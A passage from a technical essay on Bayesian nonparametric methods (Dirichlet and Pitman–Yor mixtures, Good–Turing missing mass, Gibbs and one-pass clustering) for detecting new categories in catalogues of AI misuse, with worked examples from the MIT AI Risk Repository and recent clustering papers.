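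The other common method, empirical Bayes, skips the priors and uses the values of α and d that make the observed grouping most probable. Balocchi and colleagues compared the two methods and found that, if the Pitman–Yor model is correct, both recover the true d as the data grow. Neither recovers the true α, however much data there is, and under the first method the estimate of α still depends on the prior. Balocchi and colleagues therefore advise caution with α.

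A rough argument shows why α is so hard to estimate. It enters the rule only through the sum α + dk. With α = 5 and d = 0.5, dk exceeds α after ten clusters, and at 135 clusters it is more than 13 times as large. The information about α in each new cluster shrinks roughly as 1/(dk)², so the total is finite even as the number of clusters grows without limit. Early clusters supply most of that information, so if they happen to be misleading, later clusters cannot make up for it, however many there are.

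If d is fixed at 0, the estimate of α converges to the true value as records accumulate, but extremely slowly. With a true value of 5, an estimate from 1,000 records has a standard deviation of about 1.1, and halving that would take about 400 million records. These figures assume that each record's cluster is known. In a mixture, the clusters must also be inferred, so the uncertainty is greater. It is sensible to fit the model at several values of α and check whether the clusters that matter still appear.

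The discount is more informative because it reflects the shape of the tail. Contardi, Dolera and Favaro (2025) fitted both parameters to artificial data in *Gaussian credible intervals in Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen*. They obtained a discount of d = 0.54 for a sample from a Zipf distribution, which is a power law, and d = 0 for a sample from a uniform distribution, in which every category is equally common.

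### A check against the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published frameworks and sorts them into broad domains and narrower subdomains. It has grown long enough to compare its subdomains with the Dirichlet process's forecast. The maintainers have not made this comparison, and the calculation here is original.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition, which had 777 risks from 43 documents, sorted into 23 subdomains. There were still 23 subdomains when the database passed 1,000 risks that December, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). The database had a twenty-fourth, multi-agent risks, by March 2025. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, still in 24 subdomains.

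Setting α to about 4.3 makes the expected number of categories 23 at 777 risks. The forecasts for the later editions use that value.

| Edition | Risks | Documents | Subdomains | Expected with α = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 777 | 43 | 23 | 23 (fitted) |
| December 2024 | over 1,000 | 56 | 23 | 24 |
| March 2025 | 1,612 | 65 | 24 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 1,725 | 74 | 24 | 26 to 27 |

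Some risks were too vague to sort. Excluding them leaves 706 risks at first and 1,506 in the 2026 edition. α then rises to 4.4, and the last forecast stays at 26 to 27.

The model predicted about 3.4 new subdomains after the first edition, but only one appeared. With α = 4.3, the chance of one or none is about 14%, or about 17% after allowing for uncertainty in α, which is too high to reject logarithmic growth. Power-law growth with d = 0.5 fits much worse. Even with α = 0, it predicts 11 new subdomains, and the chance of one or none is about 0.1%. A finite mixture with 25 kinds and γ = 1 predicts 1.1, very close to the one observed, but it is easy to choose 25 after seeing the result.

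This is weak evidence about misuse, mainly because people defined the subdomains. Slattery and colleagues started from an existing taxonomy with 20 subcategories before sorting any risks. Their draft had 24 subcategories after the first 100 risks, 22 after the next 100 and 23 at the end, whereas the number of occupied tables in a Chinese restaurant process never falls. Later growth also depended on the maintainers' plans, since the December 2024 update describes adding or removing categories as a "stretch goal" for 2025.

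The items are also risks named in frameworks, not events. Framework authors try to cover the field without repeating anything, even though the same kinds of misuse happen constantly. For example, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the taxonomy by Li and colleagues among its new sources. Malicious use is the most common failure in Li and colleagues' incident data, but it would count only once as a framework entry.

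The risks also arrived in groups. In the March 2025 edition, multi-agent risks made up 3% of all risks but appeared in only 5% of the documents, or about three of them. The way documents reached the database also changed. Slattery and colleagues found 34 of the first 43 through searches and citations and 9 through experts, whereas the later 31 came from recommendations. A better test would use randomly selected incidents that coders sorted without seeing a list of categories.

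### How much probability lies in unseen categories

A safety team may care more about the missing mass than about the number of categories. The missing mass is the probability that the next record belongs to a category not yet seen. The standard estimate is the number of categories seen exactly once, N₁, divided by the number of records. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

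Suppose a small catalogue holds 20 reports. Seven are about voice-cloning scams, five about sexual deepfakes, two about invented court citations and two about leaks of private data. The other four are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is therefore 4/20, or 20%.

This works because a report removed at random can stand in for the next arrival. Its category is absent from the other 19 exactly when it was the only report of its kind, which is true of 4 of the 20. The same reasoning applies to rare categories. Removing a report from a category with three or fewer leaves at most two. Eight of the 20 reports are in such categories, so there is a 40% chance that the next one belongs to a category with fewer than three examples so far. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses this kind of threshold to assess machine-learning systems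 in use, because a system can be unreliable in situations it has encountered too rarely or never.

The estimate is nearly unbiased, but in a small catalogue it can be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz for N independent records. With probability at least 1 − γ (a chosen error rate, unrelated to the finite mixture's γ), the estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than

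1/N + 2.42 √(log(4/γ)/N)

At 95% confidence, the guaranteed upper limit on the missing mass is 12.7 percentage points above the estimate for 1,600 records. If 16 categories in that catalogue appeared only once, the estimated missing mass would be 1%, but the guarantee would only rule out values above about 14%. The usual error is much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. Reducing the guaranteed margin to one percentage point would take about 257,000 records.

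The Good–Turing estimate also went wrong for the first edition of the MIT repository. Even the rarest of its 23 subdomains, AI welfare and rights, contained at least two risks, so the estimate was zero. Within a year, about 3% of the risks in the database belonged to a subdomain that the first edition did not have. People who design taxonomies tend to fold a lone item into a broader category, which makes the list tidier but removes the one-off categories that the estimate is based on. Editors who want to use the estimate have to keep those categories, or at least record them before merging.

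### Using one-off categories to test α

The Dirichlet process gives its own estimate of the missing mass, α/(α + n). It also implies that a large catalogue should contain about α one-off categories, so the two estimates agree when the model fits. When they disagree, the growth assumption is probably wrong. Two artificial catalogues, each with α set to reproduce the expected number of categories, show the size of the error.

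| True population | Records | Categories seen | Seen once | Good–Turing | Dirichlet process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 equally common categories | 2,000 | 491 | 37 | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| Pitman–Yor, α = 5, d = 0.5 | 1,000 | 135 | 72 | 7.2% | 4.0% |

In the first catalogue, the fitted α is about 207, and the model predicts 134 new categories in the next 2,000 records when only nine remain unseen. This false alarm wastes people's time. The error in the second catalogue is the dangerous one because the model underestimates the chance of a new category, putting it at little more than half its true value. The fitted α there is about 42, so the model predicts around 40 categories with only one record when there are 72. Counting the categories with only one record is quick and can reveal either problem.

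Even a small missing mass can represent many conversations. If a company flags a million conversations a month, a missing mass of 0.1% means 1,000 conversations of unfamiliar kinds.

### Forecasting the next batch

A team planning its work may want to know how many new categories to expect in the next m records. For the Dirichlet process, the answer continues the earlier sum:

α/(α + n) + α/(α + n + 1) + … + α/(α + n + m − 1)

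The catalogue of 20 reports has eight categories, which suggests α = 4.4, and the forecast for ten more reports is 1.55 new categories. An older formula by Good and George Toulmin avoids assumptions about how categories grow. Write t for m/n and Nᵣ for the number of categories seen r times. The forecast is then

tN₁ − t²N₂ + t³N₃ − …

For ten more reports, t = 0.5. With four categories seen once, two seen twice, one seen five times and one seen seven times, the formula gives 1.54 new categories. The agreement is reassuring, though it is partly due to how neat the example is. The formula becomes unstable when m is larger than n, because the powers of t then grow. Contardi and colleagues note that refined versions work until m reaches about n log n, and that no method can do better without assumptions about the distribution.

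The total number of unseen categories is harder to estimate. Under the Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes, it is always infinite. Anne Chao's 1984 estimator instead gives a lower bound, N₁²/(2N₂). For the small catalogue this is 16/4, so at least four kinds are probably still missing, and there could be many more if they are rare enough.

Bayesian forecasts also come with intervals, which are easy to simulate. In each run, m further observations are drawn one at a time, and each is a new category with probability (α + dk)/(α + n). After each draw, n rises by one, and k rises by one if the category was new. The middle 95% of the new-category counts from several thousand runs is the interval. Contardi and colleagues propose a Gaussian formula that replaces the simulation when m is large. Its intervals were closer to the exact ones than those from an earlier approximation, which tended to be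 too narrow and did not apply to the Dirichlet process.

For a catalogue of 1,600 records in 40 categories, a Dirichlet process with α = 7.3 gives an expected 1.6 new categories in the next 400 records, with a 95% interval of 0 to 4. A Pitman–Yor process with d = 0.5 and α = 0 gives an expected 4.7, with an interval of 1 to 10. It is also compatible with the 40 categories seen so far, since it would have led us to expect about 45. Each interval treats its model's parameters as known, so neither includes the uncertainty about which growth rate is right, which is larger here than the uncertainty the intervals do include.

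Once the parameters are set, the Dirichlet forecast depends only on the number of catalogue entries, n, while the Pitman–Yor forecast also depends on the number of categories seen so far, k. A sudden run of one-off categories therefore has little effect on either forecast until someone fits the parameters again.

### Software testing and the assumption of unchanged sampling

Software testers face a similar problem in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed treating fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of species. Each input counts as a sampled animal, and its species is whatever the program does with it, such as the path taken through the code. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will reveal new behaviour.

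This estimate is useful even when a test campaign has found no bugs. A new bug usually shows up as new behaviour, so the chance of new behaviour is roughly an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a bug. If a program has run on 100,000 inputs and 20 behaviours have each occurred exactly once, that limit is about 0.02% per input. Someone testing an AI model with randomly generated prompts could make the same calculation for kinds of failure, if they can reliably tell whether two failures are of the same kind.

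All of these estimates assume that the next record comes from the same source, by the same procedure, as the earlier ones. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they keep inputs that reached new code and generate variations on them. In 2021, Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. The search gets better at finding unusual behaviour as it runs, so early results are a poor guide to later ones. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to continue for many times longer.

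Red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, work in much the same way when they build on the last successful attack. Incident databases have a similar problem, as the Kosovo entries showed, and misuse itself changes. A company can at least draw a random sample of flagged conversations the same way every month and estimate the missing mass from that sample alone. Conversations that investigators find by following leads still belong in the catalogue but should not count towards the estimate.

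## Sorting records into old and new categories

Even with α fixed, there are too many possible groupings of the records to list them all and compare their probabilities. Ten records have 115,975 possible groupings, and twenty have about 52 trillion. Statisticians therefore use algorithms that sample or search the groupings. The choice matters for a catalogue of misuse because only some algorithms can take an old record out of its cluster when later reports suggest it was the first of a new kind.

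### Collapsed Gibbs sampling

The standard method is collapsed Gibbs sampling, which Neal (2000) sets out in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*. It starts from any grouping and changes it one record at a time:

1. Take a record, x, out of its cluster. If the cluster is now empty, delete it.
2. Give each existing cluster k the weight nₖ × p(x | records in k), where nₖ no longer counts x.
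3. Give a new cluster the weight α × p(x | base distribution).
4. Divide the weights by their total and draw a cluster at random with those probabilities.
5. Put x in that cluster and move on to another record.

These are the same weights that a newly arrived record would get, because the records are exchangeable. "Collapsed" means that both densities are averaged over a cluster's unknown centre and width, so the algorithm does not need to track estimates of either. A sweep is one pass through all the records. Analysts discard the early sweeps, which still reflect the starting point. In the later sweeps, each grouping appears about as often as its posterior probability implies. If two reports share a cluster in 700 of 1,000 retained sweeps, their probability of belonging together under the model is about 70%.

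The averages in steps 2 and 3 have exact formulas only for certain pairs of kernel and base distribution, called conjugate pairs. With Gaussian kernels, the usual conjugate base distribution produces a Student-t density, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The tails are heaviest for small clusters, whose shape is still uncertain.

For other pairs, one early shortcut estimated the average in step 3 using a few random draws from the base distribution. Neal warns that this can make new clusters much too rare. Suppose cluster centres follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and a record lies at 8. Only about 12% of draws fall within 2 of the record. When none of the draws are that close, the new cluster gets almost no weight, so an error in the computation looks like an absence of new misuse. Neal also gives algorithms that avoid this error.

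### How far away a record must lie

A one-dimensional example shows how the size of an old cluster affects the decision. Let the kernel have a standard deviation of 1, let the old cluster's n records average 0, and let the base distribution for cluster centres be N(0, 10²). The old cluster then predicts a new record with density close to N(0, 1). A new cluster predicts it with density N(0, 101), because the variances of the centre and the kernel add up. The two weights are equal at the distance x where

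x² ≈ 2.02 × [log(n/α) + ½ log 101]

With α = 1, a new cluster becomes the better choice once a record lies about 4.15 standard deviations from an old cluster of 500 records. If the old cluster holds 50,000 records, the distance is about 5.15. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical new kind of misuse whose reports scatter around 4 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Records in the old cluster | Distance at which the weights are equal | Share of new-kind reports beyond it |
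|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.58 | 66% |
| 500 | 4.15 | 44% |
| 5,000 | 4.68 | 25% |
| 50,000 | 5.15 | 13% |

An algorithm that always picks the larger weight would need, on average, two or three reports of the new kind before one opened a cluster next to 500 old records, and eight next to 50,000. The larger a category is, the more reports of a similar new kind it absorbs, and in misuse data the large categories are things like scams, where new variants appear all the time.

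The distance depends on n and α only through their ratio n/α, so restoring the shorter distance for the larger cluster would take α = 100, which would also multiply the expected number of clusters everywhere else. Widening the base distribution makes records near an old cluster less likely to start a new one. If the centres can vary ten times as widely, the distance for a cluster of 500 records rises from 4.15 to about 4.7, because the same probability is spread over a much larger range.

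### Returning to old records

Suppose the old cluster holds 500 records and two reports of a new scam lie at 4.0 and 4.5. A one-pass rule assigns each record once, to the cluster with the largest weight, so whether the two reports end up together depends on which arrives first. If the report at 4.0 arrives first, it joins the old cluster, which has weight 0.067 against 0.037 for a new one. The report at 4.5 then opens a new cluster. If the report at 4.5 arrives first, it opens a new cluster, and the report at 4.0 joins it because that cluster's weight for the second report is 0.27.

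A Gibbs sampler can reassign reports it has already sorted, so their order of arrival doesn't fix their clusters. When it returns to the report at 4.0 after the other report has its own cluster, the probabilities are 72% for joining the new cluster, 18% for staying in the old one and 10% for starting a third.

With 50,000 old records, a report has only about a 4% chance of joining the other report, so the sampler needs more evidence. Suppose m reports all lie at exactly 4. Each is about 3,000 times as probable under a cluster centred there as under the old one, but moving it divides the arrangement's probability by the old cluster's size. With 500 old records, the net effect favours a split from the start, and two reports are enough to make a separate cluster more probable than leaving both in the old one. With 50,000, each report initially counts about 17 to 1 against the split, but the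 probability of joining the new cluster also rises with each report it gains. At 52 reports, a separate cluster for all of them becomes more probable than leaving them all in the old one. The split can start earlier because the sampler also visits groupings in which only some of the reports have moved.

The one-pass rule would put all of these reports in the old cluster, however many arrived, because it never evaluates them as a group. Real reports vary, so eventually one would be far enough from the old cluster to start a new one, which later reports could join. The earlier reports would stay in the old cluster, so anyone who later looked up when the scam began or how many people it had hurt would get the wrong answer.

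Gibbs sampling can also miss a split that the model favours. A split must begin with one report leaving alone, which in the example with 50,000 old records has a probability of about 0.5% each time the sampler visits one of the new reports. The report may then return before any others join it. Jain and Neal (2007), in *Splitting and Merging Components of a Nonconjugate Dirichlet Process Mixture Model*, explain that one-at-a-time samplers can get stuck in this way when clusters are close together or overlap. Their remedy moves whole groups at once:

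1. Pick two records at random. If they share a cluster, propose a split. If not, propose merging their clusters.
2. For a split, put the two records in separate clusters and divide the rest between them at random.
3. Improve the division with several Gibbs sweeps that can move records only between these two clusters.
4. Accept or reject the whole change, with a probability that depends on how well the old and new groupings fit and on how easily the algorithm could have proposed the reverse move.

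In Jain and Neal's simulations, split-merge sampling worked better than two samplers that moved records one at a time. But it is less efficient at finding rare categories. If there are 52 new reports among 50,000 old ones, only about one random pair in 480 contains one of each. A team could improve the odds by picking more pairs that include a recent record, as long as the acceptance rule accounts for the uneven selection.

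### Buying speed

The computing time for Gibbs sampling depends mostly on the number of comparisons between records and clusters. Sorting 1,600 incidents into 40 clusters takes about 64,000 comparisons per sweep, which is manageable on an ordinary computer. Sorting a million flagged conversations into 1,000 clusters would take a billion per sweep.

Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. They approximate the posterior with a distribution from a simpler family, usually one in which each record has its own membership probabilities, independent of every other record's. The optimisation adjusts those probabilities to bring the approximation as close to the posterior as it can. This is usually much faster than sampling and easier to split among many computers.

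In the example with 500 old records, the two scam reports tend to stay or leave together. A distribution that treats memberships as independent can give each report an 80% chance of being in the new cluster, but it cannot represent their tendency to move together. The results therefore tend to look more certain than they should. The optimisation can also settle on a poor grouping that depends on where it started. Many versions cap the number of clusters in advance, which is harmless only if the cap is well above the number needed to fit the data.

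*Online Learning of Nonparametric Mixture Models via Sequential Variational Approximation* (Lin, 2013) removes the preset limit on the number of clusters. Its method goes through the data once and adds clusters when needed, but the analyst has to set a cut-off for opening a new one. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, worried that the outcome depended on this cut-off and asked how to choose it.

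A still simpler method, by Lianming Wang and David Dunson, assigns each record to its most probable cluster and does not revisit the choice. According to Schaeffer's (2021) notes on *A sequential algorithm for fast fitting of Dirichlet process mixture models*, they did not intend it for live streams and recommended running it on many random orderings of the same data and averaging the results. This is easy with an archive but impossible when each report must be sorted as it arrives.

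Other researchers have made sampling itself faster. *Scaling Nonparametric Bayesian Inference via Subsample-Annealing* (2014) starts with a small part of the data and adds the rest gradually, so most sweeps are fast. A random 1% of the catalogue would probably contain at most one of the 52 new reports, so the method would have to find the cluster they form in the later, slower sweeps. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) presents a collapsed sampler for mixtures with an unknown number of components. It is substantially faster than earlier samplers, provided the averages have exact formulas.

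### One pass over a stream of images

*DP-BOA* (Gu, Teng and He, July 2026) is a one-pass Dirichlet process method for images. Its task resembles live moderation because images arrive one at a time, and the method must immediately assign each to an existing class or open a new one. It stores only the number of images in each cluster, their average and their spread, so it cannot return to old images.

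DP-BOA compares the same weights as steps 2 and 3 of Gibbs sampling, but it picks the largest instead of drawing at random. It also starts with labelled examples. In most of the tests, about half of the classes are known, and DP-BOA uses half the images from those classes to train the network that turns each image into 768 numbers. It also uses them to set each known class's initial centre and shape, and to estimate how wide a typical class is and how far apart classes lie. A catalogue could use its existing categories in the same way instead of guessing a base distribution.

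Gu and colleagues tested the method on ten data sets. Their accuracy score matches each cluster with at most one true class, so if a class is split between two clusters, the images in one of them count as errors. The last column below gives the best result of seven earlier methods, two of which also used outside knowledge such as text descriptions.

| Data set | Known classes | New classes | New classes, best earlier method |
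|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets (breeds) | 63.6% | 56.6% | 57.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 57.2% | 51.6% | 40.9% |
| Arachnida | 53.4% | 49.4% | 29.4% |
| Mollusca | 53.9% | 46.3% | 32.3% |
| Fungi | 65.0% | 46.0% | 15.2% |
| Animalia | 67.6% | 43.7% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR100 (objects) | 75.0% | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| Herbarium19 (plants) | 46.4% | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| StanfordCars (models) | 58.8% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| ImageNet100 (objects) | 75.8% | 12.7% | 22.8% |

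DP-BOA beat every earlier method on new classes in eight of the ten data sets, often by a wide margin. But its accuracy averaged only 38% on new classes, compared with 62% on known ones. On ImageNet100, it put about seven in eight images of new classes in the wrong cluster.

The features explain part of that failure. When Gu and colleagues changed only the network's training, so that it pulled images of the same class closer together, accuracy on ImageNet100's new classes rose from 12.7% to 28.2%. The shape of the new-cluster density also mattered. Their method keeps the density's tails heavy by limiting how strongly the known classes influence it. Without that limit, accuracy on ImageNet100's known classes rose to 92.8%, while accuracy on new ones fell to 3.2%. A safety team that tested its catalogue only on familiar misuse would prefer the version without the limit, even though it would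 miss almost anything new.

A cluster count close to the true number of classes can also give false reassurance. DP-BOA finished with 175 clusters on CUB, which has 200 true classes. It started with 100 of them, so it opened 75 clusters for 100 new species. On StanfordCars it finished with 177 clusters for 196 classes, but placed fewer than one in five images of new car models correctly.

### Late recognition in the same test

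Gu and colleagues also measured how often DP-BOA needlessly split a class by opening a new cluster for an image whose class had already appeared. On Animalia, this rate stayed below 1.3% of images and fell to 0.5% by the end, compared with 4.4% to 8.9% for an earlier method.

The same figures suggest that DP-BOA often recognises new classes late. Animalia has 38 new classes among about 5,100 images, and DP-BOA opened 42 clusters for them. If the rate never fell below its final 0.5%, at least 25 of those clusters began with an image whose class had already appeared. So at most about 17 of the 38 new classes got a cluster with their first image. For the others, DP-BOA put the first image in an existing cluster and opened a new one later or not at all. This calculation is rough because the figures are rounded, but it bears directly on early warning, which overall accuracy does not measure.

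Misuse often comes in bursts, when one group runs a campaign or a trick spreads. Gu and colleagues tested the method on streams in which up to ten images of a class arrived together. Accuracy on new classes fell from 51.6% to 47.3% on CUB but rose on OxfordPets and StanfordCars, so bursts alone do not seem to be a serious problem for the method.

### Which parts of DP-BOA matter

Gu and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time. These are the accuracies for new classes on three data sets:

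| Version | Animalia | CUB | OxfordPets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.7% | 51.6% | 56.6% |
| No cluster sizes and no α | 38.4% | 49.8% | 54.2% |
| Fixed probability cut-off instead of a new-cluster weight | 41.5% | 48.8% | 54.0% |
| Typical class width not taken from known classes | 38.4% | 41.3% | 58.2% |
| All clusters round | 33.5% | 36.1% | 47.9% |
| Cluster centres and shapes never updated | 30.5% | 27.0% | 54.2% |

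The Dirichlet process itself (the cluster sizes and α) adds two to five percentage points. Updating the clusters as images arrive adds almost 25 points on CUB, and allowing elongated clusters adds about 15. Someone with limited time to improve a misuse catalogue would therefore do better to work on the features and the kernel than on the prior for the number of clusters.

Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. On CUB, the method took an average of 59 milliseconds per image with one graphics card. At that rate, a million flagged conversations would take about 16 hours, though the time per record grows with the number of clusters. Gu and colleagues also built a version that uses much less memory and loses only one or two points of overall accuracy.

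### What α = 10⁻⁹ means

DP-BOA uses α = 10⁻⁹ on every data set. As a statement about how often categories appear, this is absurd. CUB has about 1,500 labelled images and 4,500 in the stream, so the expected number of new clusters before the model looks at any image is

10⁻⁹ × log(6,000/1,500) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹

That puts the odds against there being any new species at about 700 million to one, even though half the species in the stream are new.

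The setting works because α acts as a threshold. Its logarithm, −20.7, is added to the score for opening a new cluster as a fixed penalty. In the one-dimensional example with 500 old records, this penalty would move the boundary from 4.15 to about 7.7 standard deviations, and the model would miss almost all new categories near the old records. In 768 dimensions the penalty is small, because with a Gaussian kernel, moving a record a quarter of a standard deviation from a cluster's centre in every dimension lowers its log density by 24. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy on CUB's new classes stayed between 51.4% and 52.9% for values of α from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹², but on OxfordPets, lowering α over the same range reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 54.7%.

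A team that only wants to sort records can choose α this way, but it should not use the same α for forecasts. After 6,000 records, α = 10⁻⁹ implies a missing mass of less than one in a trillion whatever the data contain, so the estimate would look extremely reassuring but be meaningless. The team can instead base forecasts on the proportion of one-off categories or on a separate model with a realistic α.

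### Sorting on arrival and re-sorting later

A team can combine the two approaches by sorting each record as it arrives and occasionally running a Gibbs sweep. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, October 2026) describes a system that does this. Its records are short descriptions of reasoning strategies, such as "use modular arithmetic", that a language model writes after solving a problem. For each new problem, the system looks up the most relevant clusters and adds one typical strategy from each to the prompt.

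The mixture is hierarchical, so mathematics and physics share the same clusters but use them in different proportions. For the language model Qwen3-32B, the initial collection held about 133,000 strategies. Ramji and colleagues reduced the strategies' embeddings to 128 dimensions and used Gibbs sampling to sort them into 64 clusters. A new strategy starts its own cluster if the mixture model gives that option a probability above 50%. Otherwise, the mixture model divides the strategy among the existing clusters in proportion to their probabilities. On the longer tests, the system ran one Gibbs sweep over the whole collection after every 50 problems and merged clusters that had become nearly identical.

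The memory clearly helped Qwen3-32B solve problems:

| Version | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Omni-MATH, hard problems | PhysReason (physics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 71.1% | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| Fixed memory | 77.8% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| New strategies added on arrival | 81.1% | 26.4% | 30.1% |
| Also re-sorted regularly | 82.2% | 26.6% | 31.3% |

Most of the gain comes from having the memory and adding to it. Re-sorting contributed about one point or less, and on AIME the difference was one more correct answer across three runs of 30 problems. With a second language model, IBM's Granite, re-sorting raised the physics score by almost four points but slightly lowered both mathematics scores.

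For a catalogue, the number of new clusters is more interesting than the scores. Ramji and colleagues varied the minimum probability required to open a new cluster, using the 916 hard problems from Omni-MATH.

| Probability needed to open a cluster | Clusters opened on arrival | Net change from re-sorting | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 212 | −70 | 24.3% |
| 30% | 65 | −2 | 26.0% |
| 50% | 11 | +10 | 26.6% |
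| 70% | 0 | +20 | 26.1% |
| 90% | 0 | +19 | 26.0% |

With a threshold of 70%, the test on arrival found nothing new in the whole run, while re-sorting added 20 clusters. At 10%, the test opened far too many clusters, and re-sorting removed a third of them. Re-sorting therefore corrected both kinds of error, as the one-dimensional example would suggest.

It is less clear whether the 20 added clusters were new strategies. Each sweep re-sorted the 133,000 old records along with the new ones, so some splits may have divided old records. Ramji and colleagues also attribute many of the extra clusters to the sampler's randomness, because more frequent sweeps produced more clusters. With a sweep after every five problems, the collection grew from 64 clusters to 94, but the share of problems solved was lower than with no sweeps.

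Deciding at random whether an arriving record opens a new cluster has a similar effect. When the system did this using the model's probability, as the Dirichlet process prescribes, it finished with 138 clusters without re-sorting, compared with 76 under the fixed 50% threshold. A team that has to read every new cluster would probably prefer the threshold for daily alerts and leave the random draws to the regular sweeps. It should also keep the original records and their arrival dates, because a sweep can only move records that still exist. The dates show how long the earliest reports in a newly split cluster had been filed in an old one.

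## Checking whether a group found by the model is a real category

A new cluster in a fitted Dirichlet process mixture may be a new kind of misuse, but it may also be a by-product of the prior or a piece of an old category that the kernel could not fit. Collecting more records does not remove these false clusters and can create more.

### Extra clusters that cost almost nothing

Suppose every record is a number drawn from one Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mixture has exactly the right kernel and draws its cluster centres from N(0, 1). Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, proved that the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to 0 as records accumulate, when it should approach 1.

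Under the prior, an arrangement in which one particular record sits alone and the rest share a cluster is α/(n − 1) times as probable as a single cluster of all n records. For 1,000 records and α = 1, that ratio is about 1 in 1,000. But any of the 1,000 records could be the one that sits alone, so together these arrangements are about as probable as the single cluster. The arrangements that split off a pair are together about α/2 times as probable as the single cluster, those that split off three records about α/3 times, and so on.

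The data provide almost no evidence against such splits. A record at x has density N(0, 1) in the large cluster and N(0, 2) in a new one, so moving it to a new cluster multiplies its density by exp(x²/4)/√2. This factor is 0.71 at the centre and 1.92 two standard deviations out, and it averages exactly 1 over records from the true distribution. Miller and Harrison show that for groups of any fixed size the average also approaches 1 as the data grow. The odds of two clusters against one therefore rise at least in line with α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit.

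The number of clusters grows very slowly, and a realistic base distribution makes the model less prone to splitting a single group. If cluster centres vary ten times as widely as the records within a cluster, most records fit a new cluster much worse than the existing one. Given 500 records from a single Gaussian, the model would then typically put about α/4 of them in clusters of their own, or roughly one record when α = 4.5.

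Miller and Harrison's *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) extends the result to Pitman–Yor mixtures and to many kernels, including Gaussians with unknown covariance. The general version is weaker because it shows only that the probability of the true number of clusters does not approach 1, not that it approaches 0.

Miller and Harrison trace the problem mainly to the high probability the prior gives to very small clusters, rather than to the expected number of clusters growing with the data. Given that 1,000 records form exactly two clusters, a Dirichlet process puts a 13% probability on the smaller one having a single record and 39% on it having ten or fewer. If every split of sizes were equally likely, the second figure would be 2%. In *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022), Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues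 proved similar results for a wider family of processes and for several finite approximations to them.

### What the extra clusters contain

The extra clusters don't affect the estimated distribution of the records as a whole, which still converges to the true one at close to the best possible rate, because those clusters can have almost no weight. Miller and Harrison therefore object to a particular use of the model rather than to the model itself. For example, population geneticists fitted such a mixture to samples from 216 impalas and read the number of clusters as the number of populations.

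*Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) considers the case where K components produced the records and the kernel is right. The number of clusters keeps growing in proportion to log n, at least when α is large enough, but the share of records outside the K largest clusters shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. According to Ascolani, this is because the data determine the cluster weights down to about that size, and the prior determines the smaller ones.

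For 1,600 incidents, 1/√n is 2.5%, or 40 records. This is only a rough scale because the theorem concerns the limit, but a new kind of misuse usually starts with far fewer records. The result helps support the large categories, but it doesn't help determine whether a cluster of five records is a new scheme or a leftover.

### Two ways to recover the number

The inconsistency proofs assume a fixed α, but most analysts give it a prior. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that using a prior can make the estimated number of clusters converge to the true number. The paper's general theorem covers kernels that are zero outside a fixed interval, such as a uniform or truncated Gaussian distribution, and requires the true clusters to be far enough apart that they cannot overlap. The paper covers ordinary Gaussian kernels only in the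 special case where all the data are identical.

The repair works because the posterior for α shrinks towards zero, which penalises extra clusters. The penalty grows only with log n, which is 7.4 for 1,600 records and 13.8 for a million. The proofs also require a prior that keeps α small. In the worked example with a uniform kernel, a gamma prior would need a rate of at least 38, not the 2 suggested earlier for a team expecting 15 to 40 kinds. A shape of 9 and a rate of 38 give α a mean of 0.24, which corresponds to about three clusters among 1,600 records. Weaker priors may also work, but nobody has proved it.

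An α near zero, like DP-BOA's setting, also makes the estimated chance of a new kind far too low unless the list of kinds is complete.

The other remedy keeps the model unchanged and corrects its output afterwards. In *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling*, Guha, Ho and Nguyen (2019) do this with a procedure called merge-truncate-merge. It merges clusters whose centres nearly coincide, removes those with too little weight and adds their weight to the nearest remaining cluster. The cut-offs depend on a tuning constant and on how fast the posterior approaches the truth. With suitable cut-offs, the procedure recovers the true number of clusters as the amount of data grows. Alamichel and colleagues extended it to Pitman–Yor mixtures.

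Deleting light clusters is the wrong default for a misuse catalogue, because new schemes start out small. An analyst could still run the procedure to find doubtful clusters, as long as a person reviews the ones it would delete.

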